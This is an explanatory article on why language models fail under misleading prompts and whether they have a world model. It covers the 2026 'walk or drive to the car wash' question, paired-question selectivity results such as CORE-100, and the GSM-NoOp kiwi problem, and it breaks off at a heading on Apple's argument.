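# Reasoning failures of language models under misleading prompts, and whether the models lack an explicit model of the world

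## What is being tested, and what "a model of the world" means

Large language models are the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2025, systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review of AI's capabilities and risks, still described those capabilities as "jagged", according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. For example, a model that can solve hard mathematics problems may get an easy question wrong because the wording is misleading. Some researchers conclude from such failures that language models have no model of the world and only imitate reasoning. Others reply that the networks do contain world-like structure, or that the tests are bad. Much of the disagreement depends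 on what people mean by terms such as "reasoning" and "a model of the world".

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real model would also give a little probability to every other token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Answering a question works the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" should be very likely, and after "Charles", "Darwin".

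The probabilities come from training, which CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* sums up as guessing, checking and updating. The network guesses the next word of a real text, and the training program compares the guess with the actual word and adjusts the numbers inside the network to make the actual word more likely. Developers usually then train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text.

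The software picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks one other than the most likely. Wolfram (2023) points out in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* that the same prompt therefore tends to give a different text each time. An unchanged model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time, so one screenshot of a silly answer is very weak evidence of how often the model gives it.

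A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The steps help because everything the model writes becomes input for what it writes next, so a longer chain means more computation on the problem. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the usual design of language model, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through the network. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained further to write such chains, typically by rewarding final answers that a program can check. Many developers were using more computation at answer time by the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

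### Misleading prompts

A misleading prompt is a question with a clear right answer and a cue that points to a wrong one. The cue misleads by triggering a heuristic, a rule that links some surface feature to an answer and is often right. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell gives an example from before chatbots in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A network had learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. Its makers noticed that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions. The rule worked well on similar photographs, even though a ruler has nothing to do with whether a lesion is cancerous.

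Prompts can mislead in at least four ways. First, a salient cue can compete with a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides the answer. For example, models asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash have recommended walking, though the car has to be there to be washed. Second, the prompt can include a distractor, an added sentence that doesn't change the answer, such as one giving the age of a baker's oven when the question is how many rolls remain after the baker makes 40 and sells 25. Third, the tester can change one detail of a familiar puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong, for example by comparing a kilo of lead with two kilos of feathers instead of one. Fourth, the user can introduce an error, either through a wrong hint ("I'm fairly sure it's 12") or a false claim built into the question.

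All four probably don't have the same cause. The oven prompt tests whether a model can ignore an irrelevant number. The wrong hint tests whether it will contradict the user, and a model may fail to do so even when it could work out the right answer. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that training on human ratings can amplify a model's biases, because the raters have biases too. It also distinguishes plain failure at a task from failures of robustness, where a model seems to perform adequately but fails when the task is changed slightly. Misleading prompts mostly test for failures of robustness. People have some of the same weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to whatever they heard first, so a fair test should compare models with people on the same questions.

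Contamination, meaning that a test question or its answer is in the model's training data, complicates all of this. It usually raises a model's score, because the model can recall the answer. With altered puzzles it plausibly lowers the score, because the more often the original appeared in training, the more likely the model is to give the original answer. A famous riddle with a changed detail therefore partly tests whether the model's memory of the original interferes with its answer, much more than a newly written question with a hidden constraint does.

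### From Craik's small-scale model to current usage

*What are mental models?* traces the idea that thinking uses an inner model of things to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who in 1896 described reasoning as experiments on a mental diagram. AI researchers more often cite the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism carries in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions, and can try out alternatives on the model before it acts. On Craik's account, an engineer translates a bridge into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge, rather than building bridges at random and sending trains over them to see which ones hold.

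For Craik, a model works in the same way as the thing it imitates in the respects that matter, but need not look like that thing. He said the two share a "relation-structure". His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. He also held that every working model breaks down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it imitates. By his standard, a single absurd answer does not prove that a language model has no model of the world at all.

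AI researchers took up the idea early. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s that answered questions about toy blocks from a hand-built model of them, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had given up on such models by the late 1980s because, he said, "the world is its own best model". Neural networks brought them back. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to predict what happens in a video-game-like environment, then trained a small controller to choose actions with that network's help. A recent survey with the same main title, *World Models* (2026), defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how the change depends on what an agent does. The model has to keep track of only the state, meaning the facts at one moment that fix what can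 happen next, such as the position on a chessboard.

Not everyone uses the term that way, and *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) states that it has no precise definition. Mitchell borrows a scale from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, illustrated with models of the solar system. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorised answers. A map of the planets can also be used to answer new questions, but only about where things are. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, shows where they will be next month. Only a simulator that includes gravity can show how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were heavier. Mitchell thinks there is some evidence that language models have the equivalent of maps and perhaps orreries, but not much that they have detailed simulators. Two researchers can agree on every experimental result and still disagree about "world models"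 because one means a map and the other a simulator.

Most of these uses fit a broad definition of a world model as an internal representation of the state of some domain, and of how that state changes, which can be used to predict and infer. This excludes a rule that works without such a representation. For example, suppose two people walk from the station to the library every day. One follows a rule to turn left at the bakery, and the other knows how the streets connect. On an ordinary day they take the same route, so an observer couldn't tell them apart. But if a second bakery opens one corner earlier, or the council digs up the road, only the person who knows the streets reaches the library. A misleading prompt is roughly analogous to the new bakery.

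A world model can be explicit or implicit. A visitor with a paper map of a town has an explicit model, a separate object that she can inspect, update by crossing out a closed road, and use to find a new route. Someone who has lived in the town for thirty years may get around the roadworks just as well without being able to draw a map, because her model is implicit. In a neural network, an implicit model is structure spread through the weights (the numbers learned in training) and the activations (the numbers the network computes from a given input) that serves some of the same functions as a map.

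Ha and Schmidhuber built an explicit world model into their system. In systems of that kind, the designers decide where the model sits and how it learns. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) notes that there is no mystery about such a model. Nobody builds such a component into an ordinary language model, so the claim that these models lack an explicit world model is close to true by construction and does not need a riddle to support it. (A reasoning model can write the state of a puzzle into its chain of thought, which is a readable but temporary record.) The claim worth testing is that training has not produced a usable implicit model either. Sceptics need this claim to argue that predicting text leaves out something essential.

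### What a wrong answer can establish

People in this debate often make three claims together: that a model makes a certain error, that it lacks a world model, and that its reasoning is superficial, meaning that its answers follow surface cues rather than the facts that determine the correct answer. Anyone with access to the model can check the first claim. The other two are about the model's internal workings, and they don't follow from the error alone.

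The reason is the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes competence as a speaker's knowledge of the grammar, and performance as actual speech, with its slips, distractions and limits of memory. For machines, Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence as the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Good performance is possible without competence, as when a student passes by cheating, and a competent student can still fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models almost always apply the distinction to successes and hardly ever to failures.

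Some failures have causes other than a missing ability. One is the form of the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that models do worse when the test makes extra demands. A model asked which of two sentences is better English may choose the ungrammatical one even though it gives the grammatical one ("every child has studied") a higher probability. Another cause is too little computation. An experimental network that can process its own internal state repeatedly had to fill the gap in a sentence about somebody who puts glow sticks in jars and has to buy larger jars because the ____ were too big. It favoured "jars" after a few passes and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more. A third cause is interference from memorised answers. Small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic can form a general method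 for it while the answers they memorised still cause errors.

This defence has limits. Hu and Frank found the effect strongest in models with fewer parameters and less training data, so it may excuse less in a large model of 2026. And if every failure can be blamed on performance, the claim of competence can't be tested. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Roni Katzir for the opposite view, that when language models fail "it is their competence that is at fault". That seems too strong given the glow sticks example, where the network stayed the same and only the number of passes changed. Anyone who blames an outside factor should name it, remove it, and see whether the right answers come back. If a model still fails after rewording, with plenty of room to think and over many runs, the case for a missing ability is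 much stronger.

The lack of a world model also doesn't imply that reasoning is superficial. A program that does algebra by fixed rules has no picture of what the symbols stand for, yet its derivations are sound. Conversely, a network may contain a decent model of some domain and still answer from a heuristic. Nor does an unfamiliar method make reasoning superficial. Millière and Rathkopf say that competence depends on generality, so a general procedure for addition counts even if no human would use it, while a giant table of memorised sums does not.

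### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Most of the evidence is behavioural, meaning that researchers ask models questions and score the answers. This shows how often a model errs and under which wordings, but not how it produced its answers. Li and colleagues point out that a look-up table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet it would be odd to say the table has a model of the game.

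A paired test makes behavioural evidence more informative. It uses two versions of a question that differ in one relevant fact and have opposite right answers. Suppose somebody who is afraid of losing his passport asks whether to take it to the copy shop. In one version he wants the passport copied, and in the other he is collecting a poster. A model that always says "take it" gets the first version right every time without taking the purpose of the trip into account. Selectivity is how much more often a model gives the constraint-respecting answer when the constraint applies than when it does not. This model's selectivity is zero. A model that says "take it" in 90% of runs about copying and 20% of runs about the poster has a selectivity of 70 percentage points.

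A probe looks inside. It is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact, such as whether a square on a board is occupied, from the network's activations. Li and colleagues build their definition of a world model on this method. Let $w$ be the real situation, $\alpha(w)$ the text that the network receives about it, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns this text into activations. The network contains a world model if there is a simple readout $g$ such that

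$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

at least approximately, where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the situation. The word "simple" matters a lot here, because a complicated enough readout could do the work itself and leave the network with no credit. For the same reason they want to know whether an equally simple readout would succeed on the raw input. Plain counts of which words occur together already contain some rough geography, so finding geography inside a network does not prove that the network worked it out. A successful probe shows that the information is there to be read, and leaves open whether the network uses it.

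To find out, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes to match, which is called an intervention. Li and colleagues' example is a network from 2017 that had learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held that neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. Such an intervention shows that a representation affects the output, but not that it governs everything the network does or that it works on other kinds of input.

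That single neuron counts as a world model under Li and colleagues' definition, where the "world" it models is the reviewer's mood. They call their criteria relatively weak, and do not require a network to predict the results of actions. They also allow that a network may use a mixture of a world model and assorted heuristics, so a probe could detect a world model in a network that still fails on misleading prompts.

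## The car wash question

The question of whether to walk or drive to the car wash spread across the internet in February 2026. In the original version, the car wash is 50 metres away. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) traces the question to Kévin, a user of the social network Mastodon, who got the answer "walk" from Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. He posted this on 15 February, and a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News drew 943 comments.

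He probably wasn't the first to ask. *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese outlet ETtoday, reported on 13 February that a screenshot of the question from X had already spread around the world. In the screenshot, ChatGPT advised walking, partly because the car might get dirty on the way. A Taiwanese influencer then tried two chatbots. ChatGPT told him to walk, while Gemini told him to drive and asked whether he was planning to wash the car by telekinesis.

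### What 53 models and 10,000 people answered

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one interface, ran the first large test. In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich describes how Opper asked 53 models the question with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single run, 11 models chose "drive". Opper then asked every model ten more times, and only five were right on all ten runs: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 15 were right on some runs, and 33 were wrong every time.

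A single run could make a model look better or worse than it did over repeated runs. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and then right in six of ten runs. The ranking also doesn't follow general ability very closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, had a perfect score, while the larger and newer Gemini 2.5 Pro got four out of ten. GPT-5 got seven, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got none.

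Some people replied that humans would fail too, so Opper had the data company Rapidata ask 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". Seven of the models beat that figure, and GPT-5 roughly equalled it. The people had the same forced choice between two options, with no context, and Wunderlich doesn't say how carefully they read the question. If everyone who read it properly said "drive" and the rest clicked at random, 57% of the answers would have to be random clicks. That seems too many, so the 50-metre distance probably did mislead some people. Each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether people change their answers when asked again, as GPT-5 does.

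Opper has a commercial interest in the results. Wunderlich attributes the failures to missing context and recommends Opper's own features for supplying it. The interpretation therefore calls for more caution than the counts, since Opper has published the data from every run.

A few of the answers that an ordinary score counts as correct also had odd explanations. When Sonar Pro answered "drive", the reason it gave was that walking burns calories, producing food takes energy, and walking therefore pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

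To measure how common the problem is beyond a single question, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short questions in 20 categories. One category covers hidden physical constraints, such as whether to walk or drive to return a rental car across the street, or whether to walk or sail to the dock that will repair your boat. The models averaged 40% on it, which tied it for hardest with the category about what somebody can see from a given position. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini scored zero. Each category has only five questions, so the samples are small. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would be three runs per question, and the published percentages fit three. The study had no formal human baseline.

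Giving models longer to think helps some of them more than others. Chris Hay, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Some of Opper's data support him. Grok 4.1, for example, got eight out of ten with reasoning and zero without it. But Sonar Reasoning Pro got zero even with reasoning, and in BrainBench extended thinking added only about three percentage points to the overall score of each of the two models that Tang tested with and without it.

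### Whether the constraint decides the answer

None of these tests uses paired questions, so a model that just tends to recommend driving can pass them. A second version of the question, in which the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card, would expose it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, built their experiments on this point. (Yubo Li, the first author, is not the Li who proposed a definition of a world model with Viégas and Wattenberg.)

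In their first experiment they used seven open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download and run, because these allow researchers to read the exact probability of each answer. For a distance $d$ they computed a score

$$s(d) = \log p(\text{walk}) - \log p(\text{drive}).$$

A positive score means that the model favours walking. A score of 2.3 means that "walk" is ten times as likely as "drive", and a score of −2.3 means the reverse.

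They then varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a trip to a car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. The sensible answer for the coffee shop depends on the distance, but for the car wash it is always "drive", because the car has to be there to be washed. If this constraint determines the decision, the car wash curve should be flat and below zero. If distance determines the decision and the constraint is just one more consideration, the car wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee curve but sit slightly lower.

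All seven models showed the second pattern. Depending on the model, the correlation between the two curves was 0.80 to 0.97, and the car wash curve was lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1. At 10 metres, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so the constraint had an effect, but far too small a one. The model first favoured driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash, so at 1 kilometre it still preferred going to the car wash without the car.

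Six of the seven models favoured walking under all six wordings of the original question. The exception, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving under all six. Li and colleagues argue that the model was right for the wrong reason. Its car wash curve also falls with distance, but it has so little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, that a small shift is enough to make it answer "drive".

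The evidence about the six models is strong, because their curves cross zero and no reading of the question makes the car's presence matter only beyond two kilometres. The argument about GPT-OSS-120B is weaker. A high correlation shows only that the two curves fall together. Somebody certain that the car has to be there could still be a little more certain about driving 100 kilometres, because the distance is a second reason to drive. The shift also isn't very constant. For Qwen3-8B it was 8.8 at 10 metres and 4.9 on average. When the researchers varied the price of a cheaper shop that couldn't do the job, instead of a distance, five of six models chose correctly at every price, although the curves again had similar shapes. So the constraint can outweigh at least some cues.

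The scores are also limited to immediate answers. The researchers added the word "Final:" after the prompt and read off the probabilities, so the models wrote no chain of thought. This may be why GPT-OSS-120B scored so well here but was right in only one of ten runs in Opper's test, where it also had to write a reason. Because the evidence is purely behavioural, it doesn't show how the models arrive at their answers.

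### Scoring questions in pairs

Most developers don't let outsiders read the exact probabilities of their best models, so the researchers needed a test that works on ordinary answers. Their test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of questions. Each pair has an Active version, in which a hidden constraint applies, and a Removed version, in which a small edit lifts the constraint. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

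Let $p_A$ be the probability that a model chooses the constraint-respecting action in the Active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version, where that action is wrong. In these terms, selectivity is

$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

and balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two versions, is

$$\frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2} = \frac{1 + S}{2}.$$

Suppose a model always says "drive". Then $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so $S = 0$ and its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. An ordinary test, which asks only about cases where the constraint applies, would give it 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 had $p_A = 1.00$ and $p_R = 0.18$. Its selectivity is 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91, so an ordinary test overstates its performance by about nine points. In general the overstatement is

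$$p_A - \frac{1+S}{2} = \frac{p_R - (1 - p_A)}{2},$$

or half the difference between how often a model applies a constraint that isn't there and how often it misses one that is.

The pairs are only useful if people agree on the answers. Five raters judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the action in each version and two auditors agreed that nothing else had changed. They fixed these criteria before asking any model, apart from lowering the bar for how natural the questions had to sound, which they based on the ratings alone. They then asked ten models each question seven times, with these results:

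| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity $S$ | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.897 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.826 |
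| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.819 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

All ten models applied constraints that were absent more often than they missed real ones, so an ordinary test would have overstated the performance of all ten. It would also have ranked them differently, since Claude Opus 4.6 comes first on $p_A$ but fourth on balanced accuracy. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, and the difference was within the margin of error. The human figure is biased upward because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs stayed in the test.

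The two errors usually aren't equally bad. Someone who drives to the car wash for a gift card still gets the gift card, while someone who walks there to wash the car has wasted the trip. So a bias towards driving may be quite sensible when giving advice, and selectivity is a poor measure of how useful a model is. But if the question is whether a model's answer depends on the constraint, both errors count against it equally.

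#### Where models miss the constraint

The researchers sorted the constraints into five kinds. The car wash question has a presence constraint, which requires an object to be at the destination. In the other four kinds, the means can't do the job, a precondition fails, the place doesn't offer the service, or the user misses a step or a time window. Averaged over the ten models, $p_A$ was 0.73 for presence constraints and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the others. When the question was whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, only 46% of the models' answers were "drive" on average.

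Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem is true of only some of them. On the 16 presence pairs, GPT-5.4 chose the constraint-respecting action in 47% of its answers and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so every time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 did so 96% of the time. By July 2026, four of the ten models very rarely made the original mistake, and nearly all their remaining errors were in the other direction.

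HOB, a larger and less tightly controlled set of 500 prompts by the same researchers, produced similar results. Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models tested, with an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds. HOB also includes 19 scenarios with a strong, a medium and a weak version of the same cue. Accuracy rose from 70% to 76% to 84% as the cue got weaker, which fits the gradual effect of distance in the first experiment. HOB is less suited to measuring selectivity, because its rewritten prompts often change much more than the constraint.

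Language models can make the same mistake when they grade answers. The researchers gave GPT-5.4 a description of each scenario's constraint and had it mark a sample of CORE-100 responses. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed questions as wrong, because it applied the constraint to those questions too. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no errors. Many benchmarks use language models as graders, so some reports of models ignoring or over-applying a constraint may partly reflect the grader's errors.

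### Prompts that seem to fix the answer

Jo came across the car wash question while testing InterviewMate, a system that coaches people during job interviews. InterviewMate answered "drive" when other chatbots answered "walk", and Jo wanted to know which part of its instructions caused this. The first study asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a car wash 100 metres away, with 20 runs for each set of instructions. With no instructions, the model was never right. With a short prompt telling it to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result (STAR, a common format for interview answers), it was right 17 times. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 of those runs, and in terms of the person in the three failures.

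The second study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model now answered correctly in all 20 runs, and in all 100 runs of a follow-up. Jo then placed the same STAR instructions inside InterviewMate's full prompt of more than 60 lines. The model answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in six of 20 (30%) with another.

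Jo blames the order of the answer. The long prompt included instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to give its conclusion before its reasoning. In one run it began with "Short answer: Walk." and then worked through the STAR steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. This explanation makes sense, because a language model can use its reasoning only if the reasoning comes before the answer. But the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, among many other things, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order. None of the three conditions used Sonnet 4.6 without instructions either, so the 100% may be partly due to the newer model.

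Both studies use a single question whose answer is "drive", so they can't show whether STAR makes a model more sensitive to the constraint or just more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues tested three other prompts on both versions of their pairs. These told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Of the 12 comparisons across four models, only one showed a reliable gain after correction for multiple testing. In that comparison, the prompt to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04. Half of the 12 estimates were negative.

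Ordinary scoring would have missed some of the harm. When GPT-5.4 listed the necessary conditions first, its $p_A$ barely changed, but its $p_R$ rose by 0.05, so it became less selective. A fourth prompt told models to imagine that the key resource or place was unavailable. It left DeepSeek R1's $p_A$ almost unchanged but raised its $p_R$ by 0.31, which cut its selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53. On HOB, listing conditions raised Llama 4 Scout's score over all prompts by 6.6 points but lowered its score on the prompts where a constraint applied from 67% to 57%.

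These results don't refute Jo's, because the researchers didn't test STAR and their four models didn't include Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-100 also requires the answer on the first line, and Jo thinks that answering first hurts performance. A model that doesn't reason before its visible response would choose an answer before listing any conditions. The only reliable gain was on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. So prompts of this kind might improve selectivity more if the answer came last, but nobody seems to have tested that on pairs.

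### Is the question ambiguous?

According to IBM, one common reaction on social media was that the prompt gave too little information. The user doesn't say where the car is. If it is already at the car wash, walking would be the right advice.

The obvious reply is that people don't normally talk that way. *The Car Wash Test*, an essay on a personal blog, appeals to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which describe what speakers and listeners expect of each other. If the user mentions nothing unusual, the listener should assume the ordinary case, in which the car works and is with the user. A model could ask where the car is, but Marina Danilevsky, another researcher IBM quotes, pointed out that people would go crazy if models always asked what they meant.

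In one condition of Jo's first study, the prompt said that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on six of 20 runs with this information and on none without it. Ambiguity about where the car was may therefore explain some of the failures, but the model still failed on 14 runs when the prompt gave the location. Most of the explanations that models gave in Opper's test also don't fit a different reading of the question, since they were about fuel, the environment and the short distance. An exception is Claude Opus 4.5, which suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. That would be good advice if the car were already there.

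The CORE-100 results answer the objection better than any argument about the original wording. Raters could say that both actions were fine or that it depended, and the researchers dropped scenarios where too many did. The models still missed the constraint in 27% of their answers to the remaining presence questions. But the objection does apply to some other material. In one variant from the first experiment, the models must choose whether to walk or drive to a tyre shop 80 metres away to replace a flat tyre. The researchers count "drive" as correct, but elsewhere in the paper they use driving on a flat tyre as an example of an action whose precondition fails.

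### The frame problem

Jo and some of the Hacker News commenters connect the car wash question to the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 while trying to represent actions in formal logic. A rule might specify that walking to the car wash changes where the walker is, but this doesn't imply that the car stays in the driveway or that the house stays the same colour. Writing a separate rule for everything an action leaves unchanged would be impractical. Philosophers later used the name for the broader problem of how anyone works out which unstated facts matter to an action without going through all of them.

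The car wash question is an example of the broader problem. Models seem to have little trouble with the narrow one. When Jo followed up a wrong answer by asking how the car would get washed if the user was walking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with no instructions corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo admits that the follow-up is a strong hint, but it wouldn't help a model that didn't know that cars stay where people leave them. The model has difficulty using that fact without a hint. CORE-100 tests this in both directions, since a model has to bring in the relevant fact in the Active version and leave it out in the Removed one.

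In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models that fail lack the relevant knowledge or don't apply it. They wrote 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers that encourage a calculation. The more numbers a request contained, the more often the models treated it as workable, much as irrelevant sentences cause errors in arithmetic problems. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models and avoided this error 54.8% of the time. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had got wrong, so this figure is not an estimate of how models perform in everyday use.

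In many responses the model mentioned the problem and went ahead anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did this in 44% of all its responses. Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the task. All four models then answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the models have. That seems right for these cases, but it isn't surprising, because the models had already mentioned the problem in their first response. The more interesting cases are those where the model never mentioned the problem, which made up between 29% and 60% of responses depending on the model. Wu and colleagues didn't retest those, so some of them could still be due to missing knowledge.

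They also found that a short instruction to check whether a task is feasible helped models avoid many more traps. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that had only become more suspicious would also improve. To rule this out, they would need to test matching requests that are possible, such as carrying water in a bucket.

### Newer models and the spread of the answer

The most recent models in these studies are from the first half of 2026. Li and colleagues collected their CORE-100 answers in July, and Wu and colleagues' paper from the same month includes Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. No published tests seem to cover models released since then.

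Any such test would have to deal with contamination. The question and its answer have circulated widely online since February 2026, so models trained on later text have probably seen both. In a later poll on a site run by Opper, one model's answer referred to the published test and named models that pass it. That answer included numbered citations, so the model probably found the test through a web search instead of remembering it from training. In another Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*, five of six models voted for "drive", including GPT-5.2, which had been wrong on all ten runs in the original test. The change might mean that the answer has spread, but it's a single vote in a different format, and GPT-5.2 already existed when the question went viral.

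A right answer to the original question is therefore weak evidence about a new model, and newly written questions with the same structure would be more informative. Pairs also help, because a model that has merely memorised "drive" for anything about a car wash will also answer "drive" for the gift card customer, which raises $p_R$ and lowers the model's selectivity. Pairs won't protect against memorisation forever, because Li and colleagues are releasing both versions of all their pairs, and a model trained on them could memorise both answers.

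## School arithmetic with an irrelevant sentence added

The car wash question leaves out a fact that the model has to supply. Researchers have also tested the opposite case, in which a problem includes a fact that the model should ignore. Most of these tests start from GSM8K, a collection of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to such problems to create GSM-IC, for "irrelevant context", and found that models solved fewer of them. The most widely cited test of this kind came from Apple in October 2024.

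### Templates and the kiwi problem

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. One of the originals lists 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, adds a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys, and asks how many balls were in the tube. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and sets conditions that keep the problem solvable. A program then fills in new values. Fifty versions of each problem gave 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals but that no model could have memorised word for word. The researchers tested 25 models, giving each eight worked examples and telling it to solve the problems step by step.

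A further set, GSM-NoOp (for "no operation"), adds a clause that seems relevant but has no effect on the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question asks for his total. A small kiwi is still a kiwi, so the answer is

$$44 + 58 + (2 \times 44) = 190.$$

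OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the small ones:

$$44 + 58 + (2 \times 44 - 5) = 185.$$

All 25 models did worse with the added clause. These are the average accuracies that Mirzadeh and colleagues report for some of them, in per cent:

| Model | GSM-Symbolic | GSM-NoOp | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 |
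| GPT-4o mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5 | 29.4 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 |

The "up to 65%" in the paper's abstract is Phi-3-mini's drop, in percentage points, from its score on the original GSM8K problems.

### Apple's argument

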